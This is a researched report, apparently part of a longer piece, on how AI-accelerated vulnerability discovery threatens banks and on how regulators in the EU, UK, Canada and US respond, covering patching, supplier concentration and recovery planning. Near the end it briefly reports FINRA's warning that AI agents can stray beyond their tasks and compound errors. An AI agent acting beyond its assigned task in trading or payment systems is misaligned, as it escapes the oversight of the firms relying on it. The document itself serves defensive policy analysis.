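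Other statements from the same autumn seem to conflict with this one. In September Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws found. Part of the explanation may be that the NCSC's November report was about attackers using AI against old, familiar weaknesses. Such attacks could increase without much use of the newly discovered flaws.

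The real-world attacks officials have seen are therefore much less dramatic than the test results. AI has made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, but the NCSC has not reported criminals using it to do what Mythos or GPT-6.2 Astra did in tests. The agency's forecast is similar. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups, but unlikely to change their goals. Bailey was right to write "may" about most of this in August, but by late November officials had seen the effect on speed and cost.

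### The December 2026 cryptography findings

The flaws described so far are mistakes in programs or in how people set them up. In December two AI companies disclosed a different kind of weakness, in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. Banks depend on cryptography whenever a customer logs in or one bank tells another to make a payment.

On 2 December, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), were the first to announce publicly that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws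 Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies write that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

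The statement doesn't name any algorithm, so a bank cannot tell from it which of its systems are affected. It also doesn't specify how much computing an attack would take or whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. Nothing in it suggests that anyone can now read bank payments or forge a customer's approval, and the companies report no criminal use, so banks have no reason to shut anything down.

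Banks do have a reason to replace older cryptography sooner. A patch can correct a program that carries out a cryptographic method badly, but if the method itself is weak, the bank has to change to another one. This is slow because both ends of a connection must use the same method, so the bank's suppliers and other banks have to change too. Waiting is also risky for data that must stay secret for years. A thief who copies encrypted loan files today might be able to read them in a few years by rediscovering one of these weaknesses.

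NIST, the US standards agency, has already published replacement standards, called *post-quantum*, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI write that the new findings do not affect these standards. Both companies have moved the date for finishing the switch in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is probably the most informative part of the statement, because it shows that companies that know the details have decided not to wait. A bank with a target date in the 2030s would have good reason to reconsider it.

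Although no attack had taken place, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings also unsettled markets. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove that an owner has approved a payment, rose on the day of the joint statement but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

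A model that helps attackers find software flaws can also help defenders find and fix them. Anthropic makes this argument about Mythos, and history gives it some support. Carlini and colleagues compare AI with *fuzzers*, programs that feed other software huge amounts of random input to see whether it breaks. When fuzzers became widely used, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but they also became a standard tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to follow the same course, with developers eventually using it to remove flaws before releasing software.

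Defenders can also examine their own code and networks freely, while an outsider may have to guess at both. Some defenders get the best models first, as happened with Mythos. Attackers who rely on open-weight models have to use weaker ones for at least a few months.

There is already evidence that AI helps defenders. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including one in its cloud systems that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Horne said that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core code in a single month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says that models can also help detect and respond to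 attacks.

Repairing a software flaw usually takes longer than finding it. A model can find a flaw in hours, but then somebody has to confirm it, write a patch and test it, and every organisation that uses the software has to install the patch. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. However quickly a patch is written, a bank may have to wait for a quiet weekend to restart its payment system. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can study it to find the original flaw and then attack organisations that haven't installed it.

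People who make this reply often cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos had found by April. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had been testing Mythos for only about a month and Anthropic's policy gives developers up to 135 days before it publishes the details. Better evidence is that Anthropic had to hire contractors to check reports by hand, and expected that it might eventually have to relax this checking because there were so many reports.

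Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, also argues that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. Attackers can let an AI agent try almost anything, because they lose very little if it fails. A bank that lets an agent change its live systems could cause the outage it is trying to prevent. Chismon thinks that automated defences are not yet reliable enough, and that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term.

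Carlini and colleagues also accept that attackers could have the advantage for a while and that the transition "may be tumultuous". The disagreement is about how long that will last, which depends less on the models than on how quickly organisations install patches. In the patching illustration, attackers who could build an exploit in one day had 29 days to use it. If the bank cut its patching time from 30 days to five, they would have four days, fewer than the ten they had before AI.

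## How a cyberattack could spread through the financial system

A bank that is slow to patch its software mainly endangers itself and its customers. A cyberattack threatens the whole financial system only if its effects spread to firms that the attackers never touched, or if it hits many firms at once through something they share. Banks and central banks have ways to stop the spread at each step, and so far these have worked.

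### From an outage to a run on banks

A cyberattack usually begins to spread through the financial system when a service stops. Ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays, might lock the computers a bank uses to send large payments. When computers fail, the bank normally switches to a second data centre and customers notice little. This works well against fires and broken hardware but less well against an attacker, because the second site often copies data from the first within seconds, including data the attacker has damaged.

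If the backup fails too, payments and trades do not *settle*, meaning the money or securities do not change hands on time. The bank may still receive money, which is worse for everyone else because it takes in cash without paying any out. The operator of the payment system can stay open late, and staff can send the most urgent payments by hand. In bond markets, sellers often deliver a day late and pay a charge for it.

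Other banks may then run short of cash. A bank might hold $200 million, expect $500 million from the bank hit by the attack, and owe $600 million to others by evening. Without the incoming payment, it would be $400 million short. It could borrow from another bank, or from the central bank if it has good collateral. But banks that don't know who is in trouble may hold on to their own cash, which would delay still more payments.

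By this stage customers and lenders may be losing confidence. Deposit insurance, which in the United States covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, reassures most ordinary savers. Large companies and financial firms have far more than that on deposit and can move it in minutes. If they withdraw it, the bank uses up its cash and then has to borrow from the central bank or sell assets, perhaps at low prices.

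An attack that corrupts a bank's records is much more dangerous than one that only stops a service, because it weakens the tools governments use to end bank runs. A central bank can lend a solvent bank as much as that bank needs, but it cannot easily tell whether a bank is solvent if the bank's records are wrong. A deposit insurer also has to know how much each customer had in the bank.

*Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), by the Federal Reserve economists Kotidis and Schreft, documents much of this sequence in a real attack that disrupted a technology supplier to US banks for several days. Banks that used the supplier sent fewer payments, even though the Fed gave them extra time, so other banks received less than usual. Those with plenty of reserves drew on those reserves. Others borrowed from the Fed or from other banks, and the shortage spread no further.

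In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used a simulation to estimate that if any one of the five most active US banks could not send payments, the disruption would affect 38% of the payment network on average. If other banks also hoarded cash, the payments not made could exceed two and a half times daily GDP. The real case was milder, which suggests that the damage depends a lot on how large the affected bank is and how calmly other banks react.

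There is less evidence on withdrawals. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 found that smaller US banks lost modest amounts of deposits after cyberattacks. Duffie and Younger calculated in *Cyber Runs* (2019) that twelve of the most important US financial institutions had enough liquid assets to survive a fairly extreme run by their large lenders. However, a bank can make little use of its liquid assets while its payment system is down.

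### Why a shared supplier changes the odds

An outage can also hit many banks at the same moment, without spreading from one to the next. Take 20 banks that each run their own systems and each have a 1% chance of a severe outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, the chance that ten or more banks suffer one in the same year is

*sum, for k = 10 to 20, of C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵*

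where *C(20, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* banks out of 20. That is about 2 in a million billion.

If ten of the banks move to one cloud supplier that also has a 1% chance of a severe outage, the chance that ten banks go down in the same year rises to 1%, but the average number of bank outages is still 0.2 a year. A bank that looked only at its own risk would see no change, because it is no more likely to have an outage than before.

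The supplier may well be more reliable than the banks were. If its chance of a severe outage is 0.1%, each of the ten banks is a tenth as likely to suffer one as before it moved. But a joint outage is still about 600 billion times as likely as it was with separate systems. Every bank can therefore choose its supplier sensibly and still leave the financial system more exposed to an outage that hits them all at once.

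The real difference is smaller, because banks were never fully independent. They already shared telephone networks, power supplies and software. Cloud companies also divide their data centres into regions, and most faults stay within one region. AI could make separate systems even less independent by making shared software easier to attack.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). That figure is reported in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a Financial Times report. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three suppliers had a 73% share in cloud,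 44% in AI models and 33% in data.

The cloud figures may not be strictly comparable, because the newer one also includes computing power. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey. Counting relationships also gives a bank's core payment system the same weight as a minor office tool. Still, an international survey also found heavy reliance on a few providers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that the top three cloud providers serve more than 80% of the financial firms that responded, with Amazon Web Services alone serving 46%.

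Financial firms also increasingly depend on AI from outside suppliers. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that these suppliers now provide 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms consider most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents said they understood the outside systems deeply, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Most relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances, which may help a bank recover its losses but can't get a failed payment system working again.

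Suppliers already cause a large share of ordinary failures. The first annual incident report under the EU's new Dora rules attributed a third of technology failures to third parties, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

### Three past cases

In November 2023 criminals used ransomware against the New York brokerage unit of ICBC, China's largest bank. The unit settled trades in US government bonds for its clients. The attackers reportedly got in through a flaw in Citrix software, for which the company had issued a patch about a month earlier. Reuters reported that the outage left the unit temporarily owing $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that settled its trades. This was many times the unit's capital.

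Staff sent settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick, according to Bloomberg, and the unit's parent, ICBC, put in more money to help it repay the debt. Other brokers took over some of its trades, and the bond market kept working. The attack led to failed settlements and a very large cash shortage, but ICBC was rich enough to cover it. A small independent broker with the same debt might have failed.

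The largest of the three outages was an accident. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines one at a time, so the disruption lasted for days.

Parametrix, a company that models cyber losses for insurers, estimated the direct cost to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, of which banks bore about $1.15 billion. The losses did not threaten large banks, and the main payment systems kept running. The incident also illustrates Bailey's point about hurried patching, since the damage came from an update meant to protect customers.

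On 20 October 2025, customers of Lloyds and Halifax in Britain had trouble using their banks' services because of a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. Two automated programs had interfered with each other and left a blank internet address for a database that many other Amazon services needed. Full recovery took about 15 hours. CyberCube, another risk-modelling company, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million.

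### Why has there been no crisis so far?

No cyber incident has yet caused a systemic financial crisis, as the IMF acknowledged in its 2024 report. Sceptics can reasonably argue that this record reflects the financial system's resilience. Banks hold more cash than before 2008, central banks lend readily in an emergency, and engineers usually restore a service before customers panic.

Some past incidents hit many companies at once, contrary to the common reply that they were isolated. The ICBC incident was isolated, but the failures at CrowdStrike and Amazon hit thousands of companies. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, permanently wiped data at companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya disrupted banks in Ukraine but did not set off a financial crisis even there.

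No incident has yet combined the most dangerous features. The CrowdStrike and Amazon outages were accidents that the companies wanted to fix, and customers' account records survived. The attackers at ICBC hit one broker and wanted a ransom. NotPetya destroyed data, but most of its largest victims outside Ukraine were in industries such as shipping and pharmaceuticals. A deliberate attack that corrupted records at several large banks while markets were already falling would be much harder for the financial system to withstand.

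This reply has its own weakness, because one can always describe a worse combination that has not happened yet. The record does put some limit on the risk. If the yearly chance of a cyber-driven crisis had been 14%, the world would have had only about a 5% chance of getting through 20 years without one, so a higher figure is hard to believe. But with a yearly chance of 5%, 20 years without a crisis would happen more than a third of the time, so the record does not show whether the risk is very small or large enough to worry a finance minister. The record is also a weaker guide to the future if AI is making attacks cheaper.

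### Who oversees the suppliers

Banks remain responsible for choosing suppliers and planning for a supplier's failure. But a single bank has little power to change how a giant cloud company works, and it can't see how many other banks the same failure would disrupt. The EU and Britain have therefore given financial regulators some power over the suppliers themselves.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets decide which technology suppliers are critical. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they started with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then considered how widely firms rely on each supplier, how essential its services are and how hard it would be to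 replace. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the authorities update the list of critical suppliers every year, and that some important suppliers and subcontractors are not on it.

One of the three authorities leads oversight of each critical supplier. It can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. Suppliers must also pay annual fees and name a legal entity to deal with the authorities, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains.

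The law is weaker when a supplier disagrees with the lead authority, which can fine a supplier for withholding information or obstructing an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the supplier. Such an order would be hard to enforce against a large cloud company, because a rushed move to another one could cause the kind of outage that regulators want to prevent. The overseers may also have limited control over American parent companies, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026).

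In Britain the Treasury chooses which suppliers to regulate, usually on the regulators' advice. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee them jointly. They can gather information, test the suppliers' resilience, and make and enforce rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On paper, the power to enforce rules makes the British regime firmer than the EU's. The British regime covers only the services that matter to the financial system, not a supplier's whole business. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that suppliers must keep regulators and affected firms informed, particularly during major incidents.

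The Treasury named four cloud companies in July 2026 and five more suppliers on 17 November, as reported by Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The EU's list, which PwC Legal and RegTech Analyst set out between them, dates from November 2025 and is broader:

| | EU: 19 suppliers | UK: 9 suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
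| On one list only | Accenture, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, FIS, IBM, InterXion, Kyndryl, LSEG Data and Risk, NTT DATA, Orange, SAP, Tata Consultancy Services | BlackRock, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

The British additions are critical suppliers to the financial industry, some of them little known to the public, rather than general cloud companies. BlackRock is included because other investment firms manage their portfolios on its Aladdin software, and Form3 processes payments for banks.

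Britain's oversight of cloud providers has developed much more slowly than AI models are changing. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been watching the risk from these providers since 2018, and concluded in 2021 that the risk could grow without more direct oversight. Parliament passed the law needed for that oversight in 2023. When the Amazon outage hit British banks in October 2025, the Treasury had still not designated any suppliers, and the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee wrote to ask why.

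### AI companies are not yet on the lists

Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The Treasury Committee recommended earlier in 2026 that the Treasury designate both AI and cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). So far the Treasury has followed this recommendation only for cloud providers.

The EU may be the first to supervise AI developers directly. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining the regime, but the officials gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also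 describes direct oversight as an eventual possibility.

In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. Many firms use more than one company's models, so they may have an alternative if one service fails. But switching can be slow, because a bank has to test whether another model gives acceptable results in the same job.

Existing rules cover part of this supply. Google sells both cloud services and its own models, and banks can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic's through Amazon's. In his October 2025 letter, Bailey highlighted firms' growing reliance on suppliers that offer both models and infrastructure (FSB (2025)). But overseeing a cloud company does not give regulators a right to inspect the separate company that built the model.

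An outage at an AI developer would probably do less damage today than one at a large cloud company. Wraight reports that British firms rate only about 7% of their AI systems as highly important, and 凤凰网 reports that just 2% of the firms surveyed give AI agents a high degree of autonomy. Most banks could presumably still take deposits and make payments without a chatbot or a coding assistant. That will change if they use these models for more essential work. About 40% of respondents call their dependence on suppliers a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect it to be one within three years.

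Designation would also address only part of what Bailey fears. It would let financial regulators check whether an AI company can keep its service running for banks, but not decide whether the company may release a model that criminals could use to attack those banks.

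## What regulators tell financial firms to do about AI-driven cyber risk

Few financial supervisors have any power over the companies that build frontier models, so they have concentrated on the financial firms that attackers might target. In his letter, Bailey asks those firms to handle more software vulnerabilities and patch them sooner, to plan for several firms failing at once, and to be able to rebuild their systems on empty machines. He cannot order any of this, but national supervisors can order some of it. Canada's had already made many of the same points in April.

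### Patching quickly without causing outages

Before a bank installs a software patch, its staff have to find every machine that runs the affected software, test the patch with the programs that depend on that software, and agree on a time for the restart. After installing it, they check that payments still go through. Many firms do this work in fixed cycles, so a patch released just after one round may have to wait for the next.

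Martin reports that Microsoft and other software makers have been issuing more patches. Britain's NCSC has warned that organisations that fail to keep up face greater operational risks.

Criminals often exploit known weaknesses "within hours of public disclosure", according to *Cybersecurity Effective Practices* (2026), a set of recommendations from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. By early September, however, attackers had not exploited the newly disclosed flaws on a wide scale. They may be moving fast on a few useful flaws and ignoring the rest. If so, a bank gains most by following FINRA's advice to start with flaws that criminals are already using or that affect critical systems, and to leave minor ones for routine maintenance.

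Even a bank that sets priorities well will have to install more patches, and each one can break something. Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), says in its 2026 bulletin *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that frequent patching can increase the risk of outages. As a hypothetical example, suppose a bank installs 20 patches a month, each with a 0.5% chance of disrupting an important service. The bank can expect about 1.2 such outages a year. If the number of patches triples and rushed testing doubles the chance of disruption to 1%, it can expect about 7.2 a year.

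Automation can make patching faster, but it can also spread a bad patch faster. The annex to the ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a statement by the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, therefore suggests that firms decide which systems and patches to automate, test the patches adequately, and have a way to undo any that go wrong. A firm can also try a patch on a few machines before installing it everywhere. CrowdStrike's faulty update did so much damage partly because it went out to customers all at once. Undoing a patch doesn't always work. If the patch has changed how a database stores its records, the old version of the software may be unable to read transactions made since then.

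The ESAs want firms to eventually extend fast patching to backup and disaster-recovery systems. Otherwise, a bank under attack might switch to a backup site with the same vulnerability as its main one.

Some machines can't be patched in time, perhaps because the supplier hasn't finished the patch or the bank can't stop the service. OSFI suggests restricting access to these machines and separating them from the rest of the network. This doesn't remove the flaw, but an attacker who exploits it can reach fewer other systems.

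### Planning for several failures at once

Many recovery plans assume that only one thing will fail. A bank that loses a data centre might move to its second site, call in outside engineers and send urgent payments through another bank. This plan is much less useful if the same attack has hit the second site and the other bank, and the engineers are busy with other clients. The ESAs make a similar criticism of existing plans, and ask firms to test how they would respond if attackers exploited flaws in several systems at once.

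FINRA says that in such tests, staff should practise with their systems offline, using manual procedures, printed instructions and other ways to reach key colleagues. Suppliers and important business partners should take part. These tests cost much less than a new data centre and can reveal mistakes such as keeping the only copy of a recovery plan on the network the attackers have locked.

However, a bank can't properly rehearse Bailey's scenario alone. It can simulate losing its cloud supplier, but it has to guess how quickly the supplier would restore service when hundreds of other customers were also waiting. Testing that requires an exercise that includes the supplier and other banks.

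### Rebuilding from bare metal

To restore a system from bare metal, staff start with new or wiped machines. They install an operating system from a trusted copy and rebuild the system that controls who may log in, because most other systems depend on it. They then reinstall the bank's own programs and load its data from a backup. Before reopening, they need to compare balances and payments with records held elsewhere, such as those of other banks.

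All this depends on a backup the attackers have not reached. Ransomware groups often go after backups first, since a victim that can restore its own files has less reason to pay. FINRA recommends keeping copies that nobody can alter or delete, and others that are not physically connected to a network.

FINRA also asks firms to set two targets for each system. The *recovery point objective* is how old the latest backup may be, which determines how much data a firm could lose. A bank that copies its accounts every night could lose up to a day of transactions. The *recovery time objective* is how long the system should take to return to normal.

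A long, hidden attack can make both targets unrealistic. If attackers have been altering records for 30 days, the last clean backup is at least 30 days old, and staff have to reconstruct a month of transactions from other sources. Copying a 500-terabyte backup over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second also takes more than four and a half days, and staff then have to check the balances. A bank that has only tested restoring one server may not know how long a full restore takes. FINRA lets each firm set the length of both targets.

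### OSFI's bulletin and guidelines in Canada

On 29 April 2026 OSFI emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of Canada's banks and insurers to say that models such as Anthropic's Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". Reuters obtained the email through an access-to-information request, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*. The partly redacted email mentions a bulletin of "sound practices", and the April bulletin on OSFI's website fits that description.

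In the bulletin, OSFI names Claude Mythos Preview as a model that can find flaws, combine several into one attack, and produce exploits at machine speed. OSFI argues that patching and incident response were often not built for this pace, and that attackers may hit many institutions almost simultaneously if they all rely on occasional scans and fixed patch cycles. This last risk goes beyond the safety of individual banks, and OSFI also writes that frontier AI accelerates existing risks to "the broader financial ecosystem".

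Most of the specific advice is optional. OSFI "expects" institutions to make sure their governance covers emerging threats, but it introduces the detailed measures with "institutions can consider". These include testing and installing patches faster, keeping a current list of the technology behind critical operations, and using login methods that resist phishing. OSFI also suggests using AI to detect attacks and sort alerts, and warns that institutions that do not use AI for defence could fall further behind attackers who use it.

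The stronger expectations are in three older guidelines, and the bulletin links its advice to particular principles in each:

- **B-13, on technology and cyber risk,** asks institutions to know what technology they have, patch it in a controlled and timely way, and be able to detect attacks and recover from them. It is the most relevant of the three to Bailey's request about software vulnerabilities.
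- **E-21, on operational risk and resilience,** asks them to identify their critical operations, decide how much disruption each can tolerate, and test whether they could stay within that limit in a severe scenario. A bank might find, for example, that it could do without its mortgage website for three days but its payment system for only a few hours.
- **B-10, on third parties,** holds an institution responsible for work it gives to suppliers. The bulletin highlights the principle on whether suppliers can keep operating through a disruption. OSFI adds that they might struggle under constant patching.

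OSFI's supervisors use its guidelines when they assess a bank, so ignoring one is risky even though guidelines aren't law. The bulletin is mostly about how banks should apply existing expectations to a faster threat.

Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* dates the April bulletin's latest update to 13 July. OSFI posted a separate bulletin that day about firms' own use of AI, according to *OSFI agentic AI bulletin*, a blog post by the software vendor FundMore. FundMore writes that the second bulletin created no new legal duty but reads like a list of questions supervisors will ask. The same is probably true of the April bulletin.

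Canada's OSFI says it regulates how financial institutions manage the risks of AI models, not the models themselves. The Next Web reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney, a former FSB chair, compared heavy reliance on a few frontier models to the concentration of risk before the 2008 crisis.

### Did FINRA call AI a threat to financial stability?

On the day the FSB published Bailey's letter, InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) reported in its subheading that the FSB, FINRA and OSFI had "each flagged AI as a threat to financial stability". This is a fair summary of OSFI's position, given its remark about the wider financial ecosystem, but not of FINRA's.

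The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a not-for-profit organisation that supervises most American brokers and supports the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It can make and enforce rules for its members, but it has no mandate for financial stability. In April, its head of complex investigations told a congressional hearing that its mission is "investor protection and market integrity" (Smith, 2026).

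InvestmentNews bases its claim on the FINRA *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which FINRA published in December 2025, not in January 2026 as InvestmentNews says. The points InvestmentNews cites are about individual firms' poor data, biased models, and supervision of AI-written messages to clients. A broker that sends a customer misleading AI-generated advice has a compliance problem and may lose the customer money, but it does not endanger the financial system.

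FINRA came somewhat closer to the subject in its own summary of that report, warning that an AI agent with badly designed goals could make decisions that "negatively impact investors, firms, or markets". It also wrote, on a page about its cybersecurity work, that a flaw at one widely used supplier "could have an outsized impact on the markets". This resembles Bailey's concern about critical third parties, but FINRA was writing about suppliers in general, not AI. Neither statement describes AI as a threat to financial stability.

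FINRA's other statements in 2026 have the same focus. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reports that in January Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described how brokers were starting to use AI agents and asked firms for feedback. The August recommendations on patching and recovery would help against AI-driven attacks, but the patching section doesn't mention AI. FINRA states that the recommendations create no new legal requirements. Between January and 10 August it published alerts about phishing, breaches at suppliers and flaws in particular products. None of the alerts listed on its *Cybersecurity* page is about frontier AI.

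CIRO, which regulates Canada's investment dealers, took a different approach from FINRA. Its *Cybersecurity Alert* is specifically about frontier models and describes Mythos by name. FINRA may have preferred to warn firms about flaws they could fix immediately, such as a hole in a web server, since an alert about Mythos mostly tells them to do their existing work faster.

On 7 December FINRA published its oversight report for 2027. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms have now told it that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA calls AI agents an emerging risk because they can stray beyond their tasks and make errors worse. It suggests keeping them out of trading and payment systems. This advice is again more about brokers' own use of AI than about attackers' use of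 it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in bank chief executives in the spring to discuss Mythos, The Next Web reports. The SEC has said it will check whether financial firms are ready for AI-driven attacks, according to Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*.

### The European warning of July 2026

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, used the strongest official language. Its board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) is dated 25 June and came out on 7 July, more than seven weeks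 before Bailey's letter.

The ESRB was more definite than Bailey. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026), it concluded that these models can find flaws, write working exploits and carry out full-scale attacks without help, and called this a "paradigm shift". Tests on undefended simulated networks support much of this, but the real AI-driven attacks that the NCSC saw later in the year were mostly preventable, so Bailey's "may" better described the risk to a well-defended bank.

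The ESRB pays particular attention to payment and settlement systems. It wants their operators to review their defences and the authorities to make sure that they do, but it cannot compel either group. The European Central Bank (ECB) has much more power over the largest banks in the euro area, which it supervises directly. It wrote to their chief executives asking for an action plan by 31 October 2026, with specific measures, funding, named responsibilities and deadlines. The ECB will monitor each bank's progress, compare the plans and share its conclusions.

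According to the ESAs, the ECB also told banks to fix without delay the relevant weaknesses its inspectors had already found, including those from a 2024 cyber stress test. This may be the most useful request in any of the letters, because banks already know about these weaknesses and can start fixing them without first working out how AI changes their risks.

The ESAs (2026) supported the ESRB's warning on the day it appeared and issued their own statement on 31 July. They write that the patching and backup advice in the annex adds no requirements. The binding rules are in DORA, which already requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, handle incidents and oversee suppliers. The ESAs also oversee critical third-party suppliers under DORA. They have asked these suppliers how they are responding to frontier AI and plan to examine their readiness in 2027.

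### British supervisors

In the autumn, the FCA warned that AI was exposing weaknesses in firms' cybersecurity because existing controls could not keep up (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*). This warning is more worrying than Bailey's advice to prepare because it suggests that many firms were already behind.

British rules require banks and other large firms to identify their important services, set a limit on how long each could be down before it caused intolerable harm, and be able to stay within that limit. The rules do not set a deadline for installing patches. Canada's Guideline E-21 works in a similar way, whereas the ECB has asked for a plan by a fixed date.

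| Who is asking | Who should act | What is binding | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB chair | Firms, their suppliers and G20 governments | Nothing | Faster patching, plans for simultaneous failures, recovery from bare metal |
| OSFI | Canadian banks and insurers under federal supervision | The bulletin adds no rules; supervisors assess firms against B-13, E-21 and B-10 | Faster testing and patching, AI for defence, realistic recovery tests |
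| FINRA | US brokers | Existing SEC and FINRA rules, but not the August recommendations | Patch deadlines based on severity, protected backups, offline exercises |
| ESRB | EU authorities and operators of financial systems | Nothing | Better protection for payment and settlement systems |
| ECB | The largest euro-area banks | Existing law, which the ECB enforces | An action plan by 31 October and repairs to known weaknesses |
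| ESAs | EU financial firms and national supervisors | DORA, but not the annex | Automated patching with a way back, continuous scanning, separate backups |
| FCA and other UK supervisors | British financial firms | Rules on operational resilience, but not the warnings | Controls that keep pace with AI, important services kept within set limits |

### Can firms afford it?

Banks have been guarded in public. When journalists asked about OSFI's email, several Canadian banks referred them to the Canadian Bankers Association. According to The Next Web, the association replied that its members had invested heavily in protecting the financial system and complied with OSFI's requirements. Bruce Ross, who leads AI work at Royal Bank of Canada, accepted that exploits can now appear as soon as someone finds a flaw, and said the bank was building its own AI defences. In these comments, neither the association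 nor Ross disputed OSFI's assessment or complained about the cost.

The cost could still be large. Many banks run old software that few people know how to change safely. Experts told Reuters that Mythos poses particular challenges to such systems, according to GDN Online. Faster patching needs more test systems and more staff at night and at weekends. The people who do this work often also answer supervisors' questions about it. The ECB seems to have recognised this, because when it asked for action plans it also postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027.

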